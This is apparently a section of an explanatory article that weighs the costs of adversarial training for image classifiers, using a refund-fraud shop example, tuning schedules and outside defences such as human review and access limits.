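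Suppose an online shop uses a model to decide from customers' photographs whether returned goods are damaged. An ordinary mistake costs $5 in staff time and a fraudulent refund costs $150, which is 30 times as much. If the shop's model behaves like the typical network, adversarial training saves money when 1% of the photographs are attacks but loses money when 0.1% are. The shop would have to measure *z* and *R* on its own photographs, because neither number carries over from CIFAR-10.

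In *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021) had already used measured robust accuracy in a similar model, with equal costs for both kinds of error. They found that the defence is worthwhile for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network only if more than about 17% of inputs are attacks. They suggest that a realistic share could be as low as 1%.

### The attacker's side

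Both models treat the share of attacks as fixed, but a defence might also discourage attackers. Samsinger and colleagues use game theory to examine this. If nobody punishes failed attempts, an attack is worth making whenever its chance of success times the reward exceeds its cost. Attacks on the typical network succeed 47% of the time, so a $1 attack pays off if success is worth more than about $2.13. Computing a perturbation costs little, so a rational attacker would nearly always go ahead. The defender should therefore set *p* to the share of inputs that attackers can control, and expect little deterrence from the robust model.

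Robust accuracy is an average over a test set, so it overstates the protection against an attacker who can choose which picture to alter. Someone who wants a fraudulent refund can look for a photograph among the 47% on which the attack works. For such an attacker, *R* should be lower than the published figure, and the break-even ratio higher.

The case for adversarial training is weaker when attackers have limited knowledge of the model, because an ordinary model already resists many of their attacks. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attacks on ordinary models succeeded at most 33% of the time with imperfect knowledge and 100% of the time with full knowledge. If an ordinary model already classifies a share $R_0$ of attacked inputs correctly, *R* in the formula becomes $R-R_0$, because the robust model adds only the difference. With $R_0$ = 67%, even a robust model that handled attacked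 pictures as well as clean ones would add only about 20 points. At *p* = 1%, a successful attack would then have to do about 37 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake to justify adversarial training.

The share of inputs that are attacks is the hardest number to estimate. None of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored their models for attacks, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that attacks are rare. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of predictions against careful human labels. A reviewer may not notice a tiny perturbation but can see that the model's answer is wrong. If 3,000 randomly chosen predictions include no successful attack, the true rate of successful attacks is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence.

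### How much the training itself adds

The comparison so far leaves out the cost of training. Raff and colleagues add a premium *D* for making the model robust, and with equal error costs their break-even point becomes

$$c=\frac{D}{A\,p-z}$$

For this to make sense, *D* has to be the extra training cost divided by the number of inputs the model will handle. (Two of the paper's printed equations contain slips, a missing *z* and a wrong sign, but this result is correct.) If *z* is larger than *Ap*, the robust model loses money even when its training is free.

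They also write that robust training "can easily be 100 times to over 1000 times as expensive computationally", and cite Mądry and colleagues. Those figures are far too high for the attack itself. The measured multiple for a ten-step attack with TRADES is about nine, and Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, report at most seven for the networks they tested. Without TRADES, an attack would need about 150 steps to reach a multiple of 100 and about 1,500 steps to reach 1,000. The 40 steps common on MNIST give a multiple of only 28.

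The claim is more reasonable for record-setting models, since the best CIFAR-10 run took about 9,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one. But a project can choose how much computation to use, and training the typical network in the table takes about nine times as much as ordinary training.

Training may be a small part of the total cost, whichever multiple applies. Suppose an ordinary training run costs the shop $1,000 and adversarial training costs nine times as much, an extra $8,000. When 1% of photographs are attacks, the typical robust network prevents about 80 cents of fraud per photograph and adds about 38 cents of mistakes, for a net gain of 42 cents. The shop recovers the $8,000 after about 19,000 photographs. If training cost 1,000 times as much as an ordinary run, recovering the extra cost would take 2.4 million photographs. When only 0.1% are attacks, the shop loses about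 30 cents on every photograph, so cheaper training would not help.

Raff and colleagues advise most companies not to build robust models. This advice is therefore sound when attacks are rare, but mainly because robust models are less accurate. Their figure for how many times more training a robust model needs makes the case against building one look stronger than it is for a company with many inputs and costly fraud.

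### A schedule with tuning runs

Time can be a tighter limit than money, because developers usually choose settings such as the learning rate and batch size by training the model repeatedly. Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, found that the results of adversarial training depend heavily on a few settings and that no single choice works everywhere. A project therefore can't safely copy its settings from a paper and train once.

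Suppose a project has one machine and a deadline in three weeks. An ordinary training run takes 8 hours, so a PGD run that takes nine times as long would take 72. The best single-step methods in Pan and Yao's benchmark took about 37% as long as PGD, which would be about 27 hours here. The project plans eight runs to choose settings, then two final runs in case one goes wrong.

| Plan | Eight tuning runs | Two final runs | Total |
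|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.7 days | 0.7 days | 3.3 days |
| PGD throughout | 24 days | 6 days | 30 days |
| Single-step throughout | 8.9 days | 2.2 days | 11.1 days |
| Single-step tuning, PGD at the end | 8.9 days | 6 days | 14.9 days |
| PGD throughout, tuning runs a quarter as long | 6 days | 6 days | 12 days |

A single PGD run would finish well before the deadline, but ten runs, one after another, would miss it by nine days. Tuning runs are independent, so four machines could finish the full PGD plan in nine days with the same total computation. Each final run would still take three days, which leaves little time to fix a bug found in the last week and repeat the run.

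Tuning with a single-step method and switching to PGD at the end assumes that the same settings suit both. Mendes and colleagues tested this by training three networks with 19,208 combinations of settings, attack strengths and training lengths, which took about 50,000 GPU-hours. Results from attacks that need less compute correlated closely with results from PGD, and using them to guide the search for good settings made it up to 2.1 times as fast. But their runs lasted at most 16 epochs. In a longer run, catastrophic overfitting could make good settings look useless, so the project should check accuracy against PGD throughout every single-step run.

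Many projects train a model normally first and adversarially afterwards. The same researchers found that allowing different learning rates, momentum values and batch sizes in the two phases reduced errors by up to 80% on clean inputs and 43% on attacked ones. It also increased the number of combinations of settings from 320 to 2,560, which could lengthen the schedule.

Those are the largest gains, measured against first-phase settings that may have been poor. When Mendes and colleagues compared the best shared settings with the best separate ones, the separate settings gave on average 9% fewer clean errors and 5% fewer errors under attack. Trying eight times as many combinations is a lot of extra work for that improvement. The better models tended to use lower learning rates and smaller batches in the adversarial phase, and a project can try that in one or two runs.

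Testing also takes time. For every picture on which AutoAttack fails to fool the model, its Square Attack runs the network 5,000 times. If a model withstands the attack on 53% of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures, this takes at least 26 million forward passes, whereas an ordinary 100-epoch training run takes the equivalent of about 15 million. By that count, one full test takes about 14 hours in this schedule. It would be sensible to use PGD on a few hundred pictures to compare tuning runs, and save AutoAttack for the final models.

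The break-even formula can also guide tuning. Duesterwald and colleagues propose searching for the most robust settings that keep the accuracy loss within a fixed limit, and the formula can supply that limit. For the shop, with *p* at 1% and *R* at 53%, the limit is about 16 points. Above that, the extra mistakes cost more than the fraud prevented. If the first few runs all exceed the limit, a project has a good reason to stop early.

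### Measures outside the model

Other measures can reduce the number of attacks or the damage each one does. The shop could have a person review every refund above $50. A successful attack would then cost at most $50, ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, and the typical robust network would no longer save the shop money overall, even with attacks on 1% of photographs. The review also costs money, but the shop can introduce it in days and adjust it without retraining anything.

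Raff and colleagues suggest several measures of this kind against altered inputs:

- **Access limits:** require a credit card or an access key before anyone can use the model, so that attackers risk exposure and can't easily make thousands of trial queries.
- **Handwritten rules:** add checks that don't depend on the model and are hard to satisfy while fooling it.
- **Regular retraining:** change the model often enough that an attack stops working soon after someone has built it.
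- **Audits and customer checks:** review random predictions, and look into customers whose queries don't fit their apparent purpose.

Retraining is the least convincing of these, because adversarial examples that fool one network often fool another. The others seem sound, although Raff and colleagues acknowledge that these measures can inconvenience users and add work for developers.

Case studies by Raff and colleagues show why it helps to look at the whole system. At a Chinese government tax office, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a face-recognition check and fraudulently obtain $77 million. Adversarial training on slightly altered pictures probably would not have helped, because the fakes were convincing pictures of the right faces. Raff's team recommends fingerprints or, better, registration in person. In another case, researchers fooled a face-recognition system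 with a printed sticker on a hat, which any guard would have noticed.

Most of the eight cases come from researchers or from people who reported a flaw to the company. Raff and colleagues also used their own judgement to rate how likely each type of attack is, so a company shouldn't use those ratings in place of its own estimate of *p*.

Outside measures also have limits. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes that defenders can combine several systems and offset their weaknesses with tools that don't use machine learning. But it warns that widespread reliance on shared models, services and data will make such choices harder, and that persistent attackers will exploit whatever compromise a defender makes between accuracy and robustness.

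### When a robust model is still worth having

Access limits don't help once the attacker has the model, whether by stealing it or because a company ships it inside a product that customers run on their own machines. Raff and colleagues describe an attack on the antivirus program Cylance. Researchers took the product apart, found the list it used to recognise harmless software, and added text from that list to malicious files, which the program then passed as safe. Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies in this situation. However, the training would have to use attacks that add text to files.

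They also recommend robust models for governments and their suppliers, for banks and other lucrative targets, and for companies whose models many other businesses build into their own products. In the break-even formula, these are cases where $c_a$ is much larger than $c_n$, or where attackers can keep *p* high. In an example from Raff and colleagues, a bank can often recover money it lent by mistake to an honest customer, but a fraudster may have moved the money beyond the reach of the courts. The costs of the two errors can therefore differ by orders of magnitude.

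Even then, they would start by listing the company's models and the plausible attacks on each, and make only the highest-risk models robust. A company that decides against adversarial training should repeat the calculation from time to time. As its other defences improve, fooling the model may become the easiest way in, which would raise *p*.
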